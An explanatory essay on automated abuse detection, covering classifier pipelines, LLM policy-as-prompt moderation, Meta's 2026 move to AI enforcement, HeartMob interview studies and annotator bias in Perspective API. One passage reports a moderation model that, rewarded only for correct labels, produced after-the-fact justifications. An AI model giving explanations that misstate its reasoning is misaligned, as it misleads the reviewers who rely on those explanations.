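# Automated abuse detection: atypical victims, annotators' values and group bias

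## What is automated abuse detection, and how is a detector made?

Automated abuse detection uses software to classify messages, images, reports or accounts of events as abusive or not. Social networks use it on posts, chatbot companies use it on conversations, and some police forces and health services use related tools on what people tell them.

Detectors work on several kinds of material. Harassment is conduct aimed at a particular person, such as insults, threats or contact that the person has asked to end. Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a religion or an ethnicity. Image-based sexual abuse is the making or sharing of sexual images of someone without that person's consent, and it now includes fakes generated with AI. Between November 2025 and January 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removed more than 344,000 advertisements for "nudify" apps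 that produce such fakes, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Abuse between partners often reaches the software second-hand, when a victim describes to a chatbot or a helpline what happens at home. The software then has to classify the victim's account without seeing the abuser's own words.

Some automated abuse detection needs no machine learning. A platform can store a hash (a digital fingerprint) of an image that moderators already know and block every upload that matches. A keyword filter does much the same for words. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify noted in *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) that small alterations defeat both methods. Neither method can catch a sentence that nobody has thought to forbid. A platform needs a classifier for that, which is a model trained on labelled examples that gives a new item a label or a score.

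### From a written rule to a decision

In an invented example, a man receives this message from a woman he left in the spring: "Your light was on until two again. Who was it this time?" It is the fortieth such message, and it contains no insult or explicit threat.

The platform's policy staff start with a written definition. Suppose theirs forbids "repeated unwanted contact that intimidates a person". They chose to cover contact as well as threats, so the definition includes the man's case. The staff then write guidelines, which turn the definition into questions for annotators, the people who label examples. They also have to decide how much an annotator sees. If she sees one message at a time, because that is quicker, she can't judge whether the contact is repeated, so the procedure misses the fortieth message even though the definition covers it.

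Three annotators label the message. Two read it as a jealous complaint and mark it "not abusive", while the third marks it "abusive". The makers keep only the majority label, so the third annotator's judgement drops out of the data. Palla and colleagues treat this kind of disagreement as a source of inconsistency in the dataset. But it could equally be information about the message, if the third annotator recognised something the others had never encountered.

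Somebody also chose which messages the annotators would see. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Meta, describes the usual routine. Policy makers label a few hundred representative examples, which serve as the ground truth. Policy teams then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Going from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand takes several months and costs at least ten times as much. A few hundred examples may well leave out atypical abuse, meaning abuse whose form, victim or perpetrator differs from the cases a system's makers had in mind, such as a woman watching a man's windows.

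Training comes next, and it is mostly arithmetic. The classifier gives each example a score s between 0 and 1, and a standard formula penalises it for the distance between the score and the label y (1 for abusive, 0 for not):

penalty = −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the total penalty. Since the man's message is labelled 0, training pushes its score towards 0. If the makers had kept all three votes, the same formula would have pushed the score towards one third. The majority vote therefore turns a contested case into a clear one before training begins.

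Now the woman sends a forty-first message, nearly identical, and the finished classifier scores it at 0.22. Someone must set a threshold, the score above which the platform treats an item as abusive. If the threshold is 0.8, the message stays up. Liu and colleagues set theirs using a validation set, a batch of labelled examples held back from training, to meet a chosen target for errors or costs. Finally, the platform decides whether to delete an item that scores above the threshold, issue a warning, lock the account or send the item to a human reviewer.

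People make choices at each of these steps except the fitting and the scoring. Some of those choices also become outdated. Palla and colleagues pointed out that relabelling old data is often impractical when a platform revises its guidelines. A classifier can therefore keep applying a rule that the platform has dropped.

### Misses, wrong flags and what the usual figures leave out

Suppose the classifier runs over 10,000 messages, of which 100 are abusive. Every message lands in one of four cells.

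| | Labelled abusive | Labelled not abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | caught: 70 | miss (false negative): 30 |
| Not abusive | wrong flag (false positive): 99 | rightly left alone: 9,801 |

Recall is the share of real abuse that the system catches, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 70 out of 169, or about 41%. Most of the flags are wrong despite the low false-positive rate, because harmless messages far outnumber abusive ones. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless messages, and raising it does the reverse.

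Overall recall can also hide poor recall on unusual kinds of abuse. Suppose 10 of the 100 abusive messages are of an unusual kind, and the system catches one of them and 69 of the other 90. Recall is then 10% for the unusual kind and 77% for the rest, but 70% overall.

Changing the threshold cannot fix a worse problem. The rows of the table depend on which messages are really abusive, and in practice another set of annotators decides that. If they too outvote a colleague who recognises the man's message as abuse, it goes into the bottom right-hand cell as a harmless message correctly left alone, and does not count as a miss. Measured recall therefore covers only the abuse that annotators agreed on.

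The figures that platforms publish are even narrower. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision by having people relabel a sample of items it has already acted on, sometimes using two people and a third to break ties. The sample therefore leaves out any violations that Meta missed. For hateful conduct, the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* also covers prevalence (how common violations are on the platform) and the proactive rate (the share of the violating content acted on that Meta found before anyone reported it), but neither measures recall.

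Prevalence also depends on how reviewers label the samples. Measured bullying and harassment on Facebook rose in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed that quarter's rises in prevalence largely to changes in how the company trained reviewers and organised their work, which altered how they labelled the samples.

### Language models and written policies

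A large language model, the kind of general text model behind chatbots, can be instructed in words, which lets a platform skip much of the pipeline. The platform pastes its policy into the prompt, the text it sends to the model, together with the item to be judged, instead of turning the policy into thousands of labels and training a classifier on them. Palla and colleagues call this "policy-as-prompt". OpenAI has released a model for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a developer's policy and returns a label with an explanation, as Neumann and Turk (2026) describe in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*.

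Liu and colleagues combine an instruction, the policy and the content in one prompt. The model writes its reasoning and then a verdict, and the system takes the probability of the verdict "violation" as the score and compares it with a threshold, much as before. Their sample prompt also has room for the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. This could matter a lot for the man in the example, because a prompt could hold all forty-one messages and the model could then apply the word "repeated". The platform could also change its definition in an afternoon, with no relabelling.

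But the approach has its own drawbacks. Palla and colleagues observe that a large labelled dataset is redundant, so one annotator's misreading has little effect among thousands of examples. A prompt lacks this redundancy, and changes as slight as using bullet points instead of paragraphs can alter the output. To check whether the model applies the policy as its writers intended, the platform usually has to compare its decisions with human labels, so it still needs annotators. Neumann and Turk expect the problems with cost, bias and non-English text to shrink as models improve, but they hold that a written rule alone cannot fully govern what a model does.

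The explanations may also be unreliable. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model only for reaching the right final label, its reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and it began to produce after-the-fact justifications for its answers. They got better results when they also used a rubric to reward good reasoning. Scores still bunched near 0 and 1, because the reasoning usually determined the label before the model gave it. This may make a borderline message look like a certain one, and they had to average over several sampled answers to get a usable score.

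*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested models on a hard case, slurs that the people they target have reclaimed for their own use. It was published in November, as Perspective API, an older and widely used scoring tool, was heading for closure. Agreement with human judgements was low both for models built for moderation and for general-purpose ones. Supplying definitions in the prompt improved some judgements and worsened others, and often led models to restate the definition instead of reasoning about the context. Reclaimed slurs are a narrow kind of speech on which human annotators also struggle to agree, so the results are weak evidence about abuse in general, but they do count against the idea that a clearer written rule is enough.

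### Meta's move in 2026

In March 2026 Meta announced that over the next few years it would use "more advanced AI systems" for much more of its enforcement and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg Law (2026) reported in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* that the systems are built on large language models.

Meta (2026) reported that, in early tests, its systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught and cut user reports of fake accounts for the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. They caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation between adults as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online. Meta also gave examples of a hijacked account and a counterfeit shopping site. None of its examples concerned harassment, or abuse by someone the victim knows.

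That gap matters because the successes involve fakes that can be checked, such as a scam site with a false address or a fake celebrity who can be compared with the real one, and harassment often has no such feature. Private people have less of this protection. In June 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the company's refusal to remove a deepfake video from Instagram. The Board found that people who are not public figures often have to report sexualised fakes of themselves, according to MLex's *Meta must bolster moderation of deepfakes of non-public figures, Oversight Board says* (2026).

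Meta reserves some work for its staff, who write the policies, train and evaluate the systems, make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, and decide what to report to the police. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises that no system will replace the existing methods until it has consistently outperformed them in every test.

The change has since been quick. Heise online (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests. Meta aimed to have them handle 90% of tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, so earlier judgements about what counts as abuse carry over into the new system. Some employees complained that the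 rollout was too fast and the performance measures were inadequate. Meta rejects these complaints.

Meta's main defence is that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations. A spokesman repeated these figures in July, when *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) covered complaints from people who had lost their accounts. He added that Meta's older tools had made the five bans that the New York Times had raised with the company. There is no obvious reason to doubt the figures, but they are averages over all violations. Spam and scams could account for most of the gain while recall for an uncommon kind of harassment stayed the same or fell.

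Meta uses the models to take items out of the human review queue when a model is highly confident that there is no violation, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. This frees reviewers for likelier violations and is surely sensible for most items. But if the model is confidently wrong about an atypical case like the man's message, no reviewer will see it.

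### Missed, dismissed, invalidated

In such a case, people who worry about automated detection tend not to distinguish between what the software did, what the platform did and what the man came to believe. Each needs its own evidence.

Researchers test the claim that detectors miss atypical abuse more often than familiar abuse by comparing recall across kinds of abuse, victim and perpetrator. They use labels from people who can recognise the atypical cases.

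If the detector misses the abuse, the man can still report the messages himself. Whether the institution then dismisses his report depends on its procedures and staff, since a reviewer might defer to the low score or no person might look at the report. Attentive reviewers might correct most of a poor detector's misses, but even a good detector's misses might go uncorrected without a working appeal.

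Invalidation would mean that the man was led to feel that what happened to him does not count as abuse. The concern comes from interviews that Lindsay Blackwell and colleagues published in 2017 with users of HeartMob, a support site for people harassed online. Error rates cannot show whether this happened, because they measure only how often the software is wrong. He might read "no violation found", think the platform incompetent and go to the police. Or he might have doubted himself long before he reported anything, perhaps because he had never heard of a woman doing this to a man, in which case the label would at most have added to his doubt.

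## What does a label do to the person who was abused?

HeartMob opened in January 2016 as a private website where people facing harassment online could ask strangers for support. Hollaback!, a non-profit that campaigns against harassment in public places, designed it with journalists, academics and feminist activists who had all been severely harassed. Blackwell, Dimond and colleagues (2017) interviewed 18 HeartMob users for *Classification and Its Consequences for Online Harassment*, and the worry about invalidation rests largely on what a few of them said.

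A HeartMob user who wanted help wrote an account of what had happened. The user then chose from two drop-down lists, one for the type of harassment, such as stalking or doxing (publishing private details such as a home address), and one for the motive the user saw behind it, such as racism or misogyny. Moderators had to approve each case before volunteers could send messages of support or help report the abuse to the platform where it had happened. By February 2017 the moderators had approved 86 cases.

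The researchers emailed everyone with an account and interviewed the 18 adults who followed through, for 52 minutes on average. Eleven had experienced harassment, and seven had joined only to help others. The researchers asked open questions about a recent or difficult experience, the support people had received and what "online harassment" meant to them.

Acceptance clearly did some good. One man said that people facing harassment normally had nowhere to go, but on HeartMob somebody at least heard them. A writer who had seen hundreds of strangers wish her dead called the site harm reduction, which couldn't solve the problem but made being online bearable. One volunteer, who taught people about violence for a living, said that reading the cases showed her things she had only talked about before. Blackwell and colleagues add that when a site visibly labels harassment as such, onlookers learn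 what the community won't accept.

### The people who felt that their case did not count

A 43-year-old white man had lost several job opportunities because a former associate had posted defamatory claims about him, and he had spent thousands of dollars trying to clear his record. He joined HeartMob to find somebody in the same position. He struggled to work out which box to tick, found nobody like himself, and thought most people wouldn't call his experience online harassment. He considered discrimination against lesbian and gay people more important, and said, "I don't think the world would feel sorry for someone like me."

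After a 51-year-old woman left a man, he built a website suggesting that she had worked as a prostitute. He included her contact details and professional history, and sent it to more than 300 of her friends, relatives, colleagues and clients. At one point there were 14 such sites, and she had been working with the police and Google for over four years to get them removed. HeartMob had greatly helped her feel less alone, but she said that reading other people's stories there made her realise things could be a lot worse.

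Several others felt out of place in milder ways. One participant's schoolmates had impersonated them online to harass a favourite teacher, and the cases on HeartMob made that seem trivial. A 64-year-old woman who had been harassed had never thought of asking the site for help, because most of the people she supported there were much younger. A gay man whose own story concerned Wikipedia looked for similar ones and found no LGBT cases in the queue. A 45-year-old who had published controversial views on gender applied to become a trusted helper, and HeartMob turned her down. She suspected her views were the reason and guessed the site wouldn't help her as a victim either.

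The big platforms rejected people more bluntly. A 31-year-old writer spent several hours reporting tweets and estimated that Twitter had found fewer than one in ten of them threatening. She learned that a message calling her a whore and telling her to shut up could be within the rules because it contained no threat. This frightened her and put her off using the platforms.

### Categories as moral choices

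Blackwell and colleagues explain these reactions with two older pieces of sociology. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) examined classification systems ranging from medical codes to the racial registers of apartheid South Africa. They argued that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They thought this was inescapable and not bad in itself, but still a dangerous ethical choice. One of their examples is the American immigration service, which labelled some races and social classes desirable, leading to quotas that favoured affluent people from northern and western Europe. People rarely notice such categories until they break down or somebody fights over them.

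The missing checkbox was a small breakdown of this kind. HeartMob's designers drew on the experience of the activists and journalists in their workshop, and were presumably not thinking of a smear by a former associate.

In *Residual Categories*, Star (2010) examined the leftover boxes that almost every form contains, such as "none of the above" and "not elsewhere specified". Designers use them to discard information they consider irrelevant. The official list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand had 77 such groups, for jobs that too few people held to matter statistically, and Star pointed out that the prime minister would fall into one of them. She also distinguished being the only "other" from being one of twenty million. An isolated teenager in 1979 with Kaposi's sarcoma, the rare cancer that became a common symptom of AIDS, suffered alone, whereas a large group of sufferers can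 become a social movement. This closely fits the defamed man, who seems to have minded the lack of a box mainly because he had hoped to find others in his position.

The other source is the sociologist Howard Becker's *Outsiders*, a 1963 study of rule-breaking. Becker argued that deviance depends on both the act and the response of a group, which makes a rule, applies it to a particular person and so marks that person as an outsider. The Open University's *Discovering disorder* presents his starting point in a table much like the one for a detector's errors, which shows that some people commit the act and escape the label, while others receive the label without having done anything. Becker also held that labels can change how people behave. Blackwell and colleagues draw on this last idea when they say that their participants, finding no category that fitted, came to see themselves as outsiders.

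I would call this a loose fit if the sociology is supposed to explain self-doubt.

Unlike Becker's outsider, who receives an unwanted label for breaking a rule, the HeartMob users had broken no rule and wanted a label that they couldn't get.

Becker observed that how readily people treat an act as an offence depends on who did it and who feels harmed by it. That would help explain why two annotators might read a woman's fortieth message to a man as a jealous complaint. He also gave "outsider" a second meaning. The person being judged may reject the rule, think the judges incompetent or not entitled to judge, and regard them as the outsiders. So on Becker's account, someone told that their case doesn't count may not believe it.

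### How far the interviews go

Blackwell and colleagues' participants met obstacles in a drop-down list, a site's moderators and the replies of large platforms. The study did not include a classifier, so its warning that automatic detection could worsen existing inequalities is a prediction. It may well be right, since a classifier also sorts cases into categories that somebody else has chosen. But HeartMob's users saw the categories while describing their own abuse and could compare their cases with other people's, whereas hardly anyone sees a classifier's label. The man who receives the forty-first message would learn his label only if he reported the message and the platform replied, and the paper's evidence on platform replies comes mainly from the writer.

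She was frightened and angry and thought the rules were wrong, but she did not doubt herself. The participants who played down their own abuse did so after reading about other people's, which could happen in any support group, with or without labels. The woman with the 14 websites may have said "It could be a lot worse" because she no longer took her own case seriously, or because the thought comforted her. The defamed man may have expected little sympathy before he saw the list, and a single interview can't separate the attitudes he already had from the site's effect on him.

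Blackwell and colleagues conclude that people who receive a "no violation" reply become more isolated and may minimise what happened to them. The isolation is plausible, but the paper quotes nobody who says a platform's reply led them to minimise their abuse, and nobody who describes HeartMob's moderators turning down their case.

The sample is also small and narrow. Fourteen of the 18 participants described themselves simply as white, and none identified as transgender. The authors, who are all white, call the absence of people of colour a significant limitation, because racist harassment differs in kind. All the participants had answered an email from the support site HeartMob, so the study probably missed anyone the site had put off completely. One of the authors, Jill Dimond, had helped to design the site, which if anything makes the criticisms of it more credible.

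### Whom should the categories serve?

Blackwell and colleagues advise platforms to design for the people most vulnerable to abuse, meaning those whom racism, sexism and similar systems already disadvantage. They expect this to produce technology that serves everyone better. HeartMob was an attempt to do this, but several of the people who felt out of place there did not belong to the groups it was built for. The defamed man, the woman with the 14 websites and the 64-year-old are all white and heterosexual. Blackwell and colleagues partly acknowledge this difficulty, noting that the wish for a site open to everyone may conflict with HeartMob's goals, and that moderators' choices will inevitably exclude some people from more privileged groups.

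Blackwell and colleagues have a decent reply, though they don't spell it out. If Bowker and Star are right, no list of categories suits everyone equally, and a designer can only choose whom it suits badly. Blackwell and colleagues think the large platforms' categories already favour the majority, partly because most of the people who build them are white men. A small site that favours minorities offsets this a little. The defamed man also had thousands of dollars to spend on his problem, while a poorer user might have had only HeartMob. But a gay man found no LGBT cases on the site, so it could also fail the people it was meant for, and its priorities don't fully explain its gaps.

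This works for a support site with 86 cases. It is much less convincing for a platform with billions of users, where a person who doesn't fit has nowhere else to take a complaint about that platform's content. It also ties vulnerability closely to group membership, but a man who has lost his livelihood to a smear and knows nobody in the same position is vulnerable in the ordinary sense.

Surveys support both sides. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) questioned more than 16,000 adults in ten countries for *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*. Men and women had experienced image-based sexual abuse at the same overall rate, so a man who reports it is not unusual. However, women reported greater harm and LGBTQ+ people had experienced it more often, which is a reason to give both groups priority. Schoenebeck, Lampe and Triệu, two of whom were HeartMob researchers, later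 ran three online surveys of American adults. Respondents rated damage to reputation, doxing and the sharing of intimate photographs as more harmful than other types of harassment. The defamed man apparently ranked his own case lower than the public would have.

The woman with the 14 websites wanted HeartMob to sort cases by what the harasser had done and how it had harmed the victim, so that people in similar trouble could find one another. This avoids ranking groups, and it would have helped the defamed man without taking anything from the users whom the site put first.

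### Institutional betrayal

Using HeartMob was optional, but people depend far more on the platforms where the abuse happens, because only the platform can remove the material or the abuser's account. In *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025), Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues examined how this dependence affects people who report non-consensual intimate imagery, also called image-based sexual abuse. Between April and August 2025 they interviewed 13 adults in the United States, for 106 minutes on average, with a certified crisis counsellor present.

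They interpret the interviews through the idea of institutional betrayal, the harm that an institution adds to a trauma by responding badly, or not at all, to someone who trusted or relied on it. Psychologists have studied it mostly in schools, armed forces, churches, workplaces and health services, usually with a questionnaire. The current version has 12 items, which cover, among other things, whether the institution made the experience hard to report, denied it in some way or punished the person for reporting it. On the original version, agreement with any one item counted as evidence of betrayal.

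The participants' trouble often began with the reporting form. Somebody had stolen one participant's erotic photographs, opened an Instagram account in their name and set up a website soliciting sex from their followers. This was impersonation, harassment and a breach of the rules on sexual content, but the form allowed only one category, so the participant searched online for the one most likely to get a result. In another case, an impersonator targeted Muslim users with an account whose profile picture showed a woman in leggings. She didn't mind some people seeing her dressed like that, but being shown that way to this audience shamed her. A form that covers one account or one image at a time has no place to report that kind of harm.

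Apart from the form, participants complained most often about silence or delay. Some got an answer and found it worse than silence. One woman reported accounts that used her nude photographs as a profile picture and sent her slurs and threats, and Instagram decided that they did not violate its terms. Another participant, while still a minor, reported a man on Discord who had offered her money for sexual images. The chat server's volunteer moderators banned her for endangering herself. In a later report to Reddit, she left things out because she feared a second ban.

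Some participants gave up on the platforms. Others stopped reporting and came to see such abuse as an ordinary part of life online. Seeing abuse as ordinary is different from doubting that it was abuse, but either could stop someone from asking for help.

Thirteen interviews can't show how common any of this is. Everyone in the study had at least begun a report, and the researchers recruited some participants through an advocacy organisation and accounts popular with survivors, where bad experiences are probably over-represented. Participants didn't fill in the questionnaire. Qiwei and colleagues sorted what people said under its items, so any bad treatment people described would count as betrayal. They also didn't study detection software. Participants often couldn't tell whether a person or a program had handled their report, and one said it didn't feel as if there was a human on the other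 side.

Most of the support for this idea comes from older research on institutions. Qiwei and colleagues cite findings that link institutional betrayal after sexual violence to worse health, more self-blame and less help-seeking, beyond the effects of the original trauma. Self-blame is probably the closest thing to invalidation that researchers in this field have measured. But the questionnaire records the victim's own view of the institution, and a person in deep distress may judge it more harshly, so the link could run in both directions. Estimates of how many victims of sexual violence experience betrayal range from about half to nearly all, which suggests that much depends on whom researchers ask.

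A university's disciplinary office is also very different from a form letter. Peterson, Cruz-Sánchez and Orchowski, who interviewed 51 survivors of sexual victimisation about the support they wanted, start from the premise that other people's reactions to a disclosure can strongly affect a survivor's well-being. Because an automated reply is so obviously impersonal, it might hurt either less or more than a sceptical friend's reaction.

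### "No violation" as a verdict on a rule

Platforms can fairly object that critics read too much into their replies. WAM!'s *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015) explains that platforms judge reports of harassment against their terms of use and other policies. "No violation" therefore means only that an item broke none of those rules, not that nothing happened or that the person wasn't hurt. Platforms also keep some rules narrow on purpose to protect speech, and some victims want them to. The HeartMob user with unpopular views on gender thought that social media should allow political opinions she found racist.

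The objection is right about what the words mean, but people may still understand them differently. Researchers at RMIT, an Australian university, reviewed platforms' reporting forms and found that the forms lacked links to the policies, hid how the platform reaches its decisions and left no space for people to describe what happened in their own words. Someone who picks "harassment" from a list and gets back "no violation", without seeing the rule, could easily read the answer as "not harassment".

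The people who received such replies mostly separated the platform's decision from their own view of what had happened to them. The woman whose nude photographs Instagram had left up said that perhaps the chief executive should revisit the terms. The writer on Twitter was appalled by how much the policies allowed. Both women blamed the rule, much as Becker's outsiders pass judgement on their own judges. Qiwei and colleagues hold that a refusal of this kind signals to victims that their experience doesn't matter, and it may well still feel that way.

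They also had strong cases, since nobody needs a platform to confirm that threats and stolen nude photographs are abuse. The man with the forty-one messages has weaker grounds for disputing a refusal, because no single message looks serious and he may never have heard of a case like his. If a reply can make people doubt their own experience, it probably affects those who were already unsure. Neither study quotes anyone in that position who had just received a "no violation" reply.

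Silence may harm people who report abuse more than a refusal does. In PEN America's *Shouting into the Void*, writers and journalists use the title phrase to describe what reporting abuse is like. One of Qiwei's participants was glad to get follow-up emails even when they said a site was still up, because the participant could then try something else. Another preferred a plain refusal with an explanation to waiting indefinitely. Better-worded replies might therefore help a good deal even where the rule stays the same.

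### What nobody seems to have measured

In a survey by Umbach and colleagues, 38.8% of respondents who had experienced image-based sexual abuse had reported it to a platform or elsewhere. Another 14.3% had told someone without making a report, 30.9% had told nobody, and the rest did not answer. These figures don't separate people whose reports were refused from those whose reports were accepted, but they suggest that a platform's decision can directly affect only a minority of victims. A platform's reputation may affect others. One of Qiwei's participants expected little from reporting intimate images because Facebook had handled reports of scams so badly.

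No experiment appears to have tested what a rejected report does to the person who made it. The obvious experiment, telling randomly chosen victims that their abuse doesn't count, would be cruel. Having volunteers read invented cases is safer, but it can't show whether a rejection makes victims doubt their own experience.

Platforms could use the reports they already receive to study how a label affects the person who made the report. Where a system applies a threshold, reports that score just below it closely resemble those that score just above it, yet the people who made them get opposite answers. A platform could ask both groups some weeks later whether they regard what happened to them as abuse. Any difference would combine the effect of the answer with the effect of removing the post, so a cleaner test would vary only the wording of refusals. Half of the people whose reports are rejected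 could receive the standard message, and the other half could receive one that names the rule and adds that the decision is not a judgement on whether they were harassed. Both tests would miss people who no longer answer messages from the platform.

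## How do the values of makers and annotators get into a detector?

A reply such as "no violation" depends on how some people defined abuse and others labelled examples of it, long before anyone made a report. Perspective API is a good case for studying both steps, because outsiders have examined it for almost a decade and its makers have published more about it than most competitors have about their own tools.

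Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google. Since 2017, websites have been able to send it a short text and get back a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and the New York Times used it on readers' comments. Jigsaw will switch it off on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason, and offers existing users no direct help with moving to another service.

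### What Perspective counted as abuse

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive people out of the conversation. This suits a newspaper, which wants readers to keep talking under its articles. It also assumes that the person who needs protection is taking part in a public conversation and could leave it. A man whose former partner has sent him forty-one messages is not in a conversation he can leave. A classifier that followed this definition perfectly would probably give her messages a low toxicity score.

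In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues doubt that the definition works even for public threads. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there, so toxic material seems to keep many readers engaged. Perspective scores only the words of a comment, but whether the comment drives someone away also depends on the reader.

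Under the published definition, a toxic comment must be both rude and likely to make people leave. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotators' instructions required only one of these, so a rude joke that would drive nobody away could enter the training data as toxic. The looser rule might also have helped with atypical abuse, since a polite message that frightens its reader into silence would count as toxic. Outsiders cannot tell whether annotators used it that way, because Jigsaw did not document who they were, what procedure they followed or where the texts came from.

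More is known about an earlier project on Wikipedia comments, from which Perspective partly grew. *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) reproduces the question that the project's paid online workers answered. The question's two "toxic" options described comments likely to make "you" leave a discussion, whereas Jigsaw's definition refers to "people". Each rating therefore depended partly on how readily the worker would leave a discussion because of such comments.

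Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without numbering the versions or publishing a full list of changes. It had good reason to retrain, since slurs and coded insults change quickly. But when researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Outsiders could not find out whose judgement of these prompts had changed.

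Jigsaw deserves some credit for publishing one of Perspective's worst failures itself and running a public competition to fix it. Hartmann and colleagues warn that the amount of criticism Perspective received is not evidence that it was worse than tools nobody can inspect.

Perspective's definition of toxicity will also outlast the tool itself. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. In 29 of them, researchers used it to filter language models' training text, and in 61 they used it to evaluate language models. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions. A platform that has never used Perspective may therefore still be running software that learned Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

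### Annotators' beliefs

The missing record of Perspective's annotators matters if people read the same post differently. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they do by asking 641 Americans to rate the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (a dialect common among Black Americans), and five contained swearing. The participants also answered questions about their identity and attitudes.

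For the anti-Black posts, annotators' beliefs mattered most. Annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, which measures resentment of minorities and denial that racial inequality exists, gave lower racism ratings. The correlation was −0.57, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Annotators who believed that hate speech is harmful gave higher ratings (0.53). Those who opposed restrictions on offensive speech gave lower ratings (−0.47), as did conservatives compared with liberals (−0.44).

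Annotators' identity had a smaller effect. Women's racism ratings were higher than men's by about a third of a standard deviation. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly on whether the posts were racist, but Black annotators rated them slightly more offensive, with an average of 3.85 out of 5 compared with 3.59 for white annotators.

The pattern reversed for the harmless dialect posts, which annotators with higher racist-belief scores rated as slightly more racist (0.09). In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, conservatives rated dialect posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Sap and colleagues had expected white annotators to judge the dialect more harshly than Black annotators would, but the annotators' race made no significant difference in either study.

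The correlation of −0.57 overstates how much an annotator's beliefs affect a single label. In the first study, the researchers averaged each person's ratings over five posts they had picked as clear examples, and averaging removes much of the noise in individual judgements. The second study was closer to how real datasets are made, with six annotators for each post. Its coefficients for racist beliefs were −0.13 for offensiveness and −0.19 for racism. These aren't strictly comparable with the earlier figures, but they suggest a much weaker effect.

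Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with their annotators' ratings. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators with stronger racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators with weaker ones. The difference was just short of statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues call this comparison a pilot. Both correlations are low, so Perspective's scores didn't match either group's ratings well.

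Stereotypes can influence labels even when an annotator has no hostile beliefs. Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, asked 857 American adults to rate a typical member of eight groups, among them women, Muslims, immigrants and liberals, for traits such as friendliness and intelligence. The participants then decided whether 56 posts about those groups were hate speech. They gave more hate labels to posts about groups they saw as more competent. The increase was about 3% for each extra point on an eight-point scale, which compounds to roughly 23% between the bottom and top of the scale.

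Davani and colleagues got a different result from 18 trained research assistants who had labelled 27,665 posts. This time they estimated stereotypes by measuring how closely a group's name is associated with words for competence in a large body of text. The assistants disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups with low competence scores, but overall they labelled more of those posts as hate. Davani and colleagues suggest that trained annotators look out for the groups that people usually attack. Platforms probably want this for most hate speech, but it could disadvantage an unusual victim such as a man, because "man" had the closest association with competence of all the group words. This evidence is only suggestive, because the data concern hate speech rather than harassment by a former partner.

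When Davani and colleagues trained a classifier on the assistants' majority labels, it produced more false positives and more false negatives on posts about groups with low scores for warmth and competence. This is their weakest evidence that annotators' stereotypes cause a classifier's errors. The stereotype scores came from general text, and the classifier started from a language model trained on general text, so it could have learned the same associations without the annotators' labels.

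### Annotators who share the target's identity

If annotators' backgrounds affect their labels, one remedy is to choose annotators more carefully. Binns and colleagues tried to measure the effect of annotators' gender. They took 100,000 Wikipedia comments, each labelled by ten workers, and trained ten classifiers on men's labels, ten on women's and ten on an equal mix. On average, women rated the comments very slightly less toxic than men did and agreed with one another less.

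The classifiers trained on men's labels caught 46% of the comments that men had found toxic and 42% of those that women had. The classifiers trained on women's labels caught 47% and 43%. These were simple word-counting models whose low recall is out of date, but the comparison is still useful. Changing whose labels the classifier learned from moved recall by one percentage point, while changing whose labels it was tested on moved it by four. Only 29% of the workers gave their gender as female, against 56% male, so the usual practice of testing on everybody's labels together would have hidden most of this gap. Binns and colleagues describe the gap as more wrong flags for women, but a lower true positive rate would normally mean more missed toxic comments.

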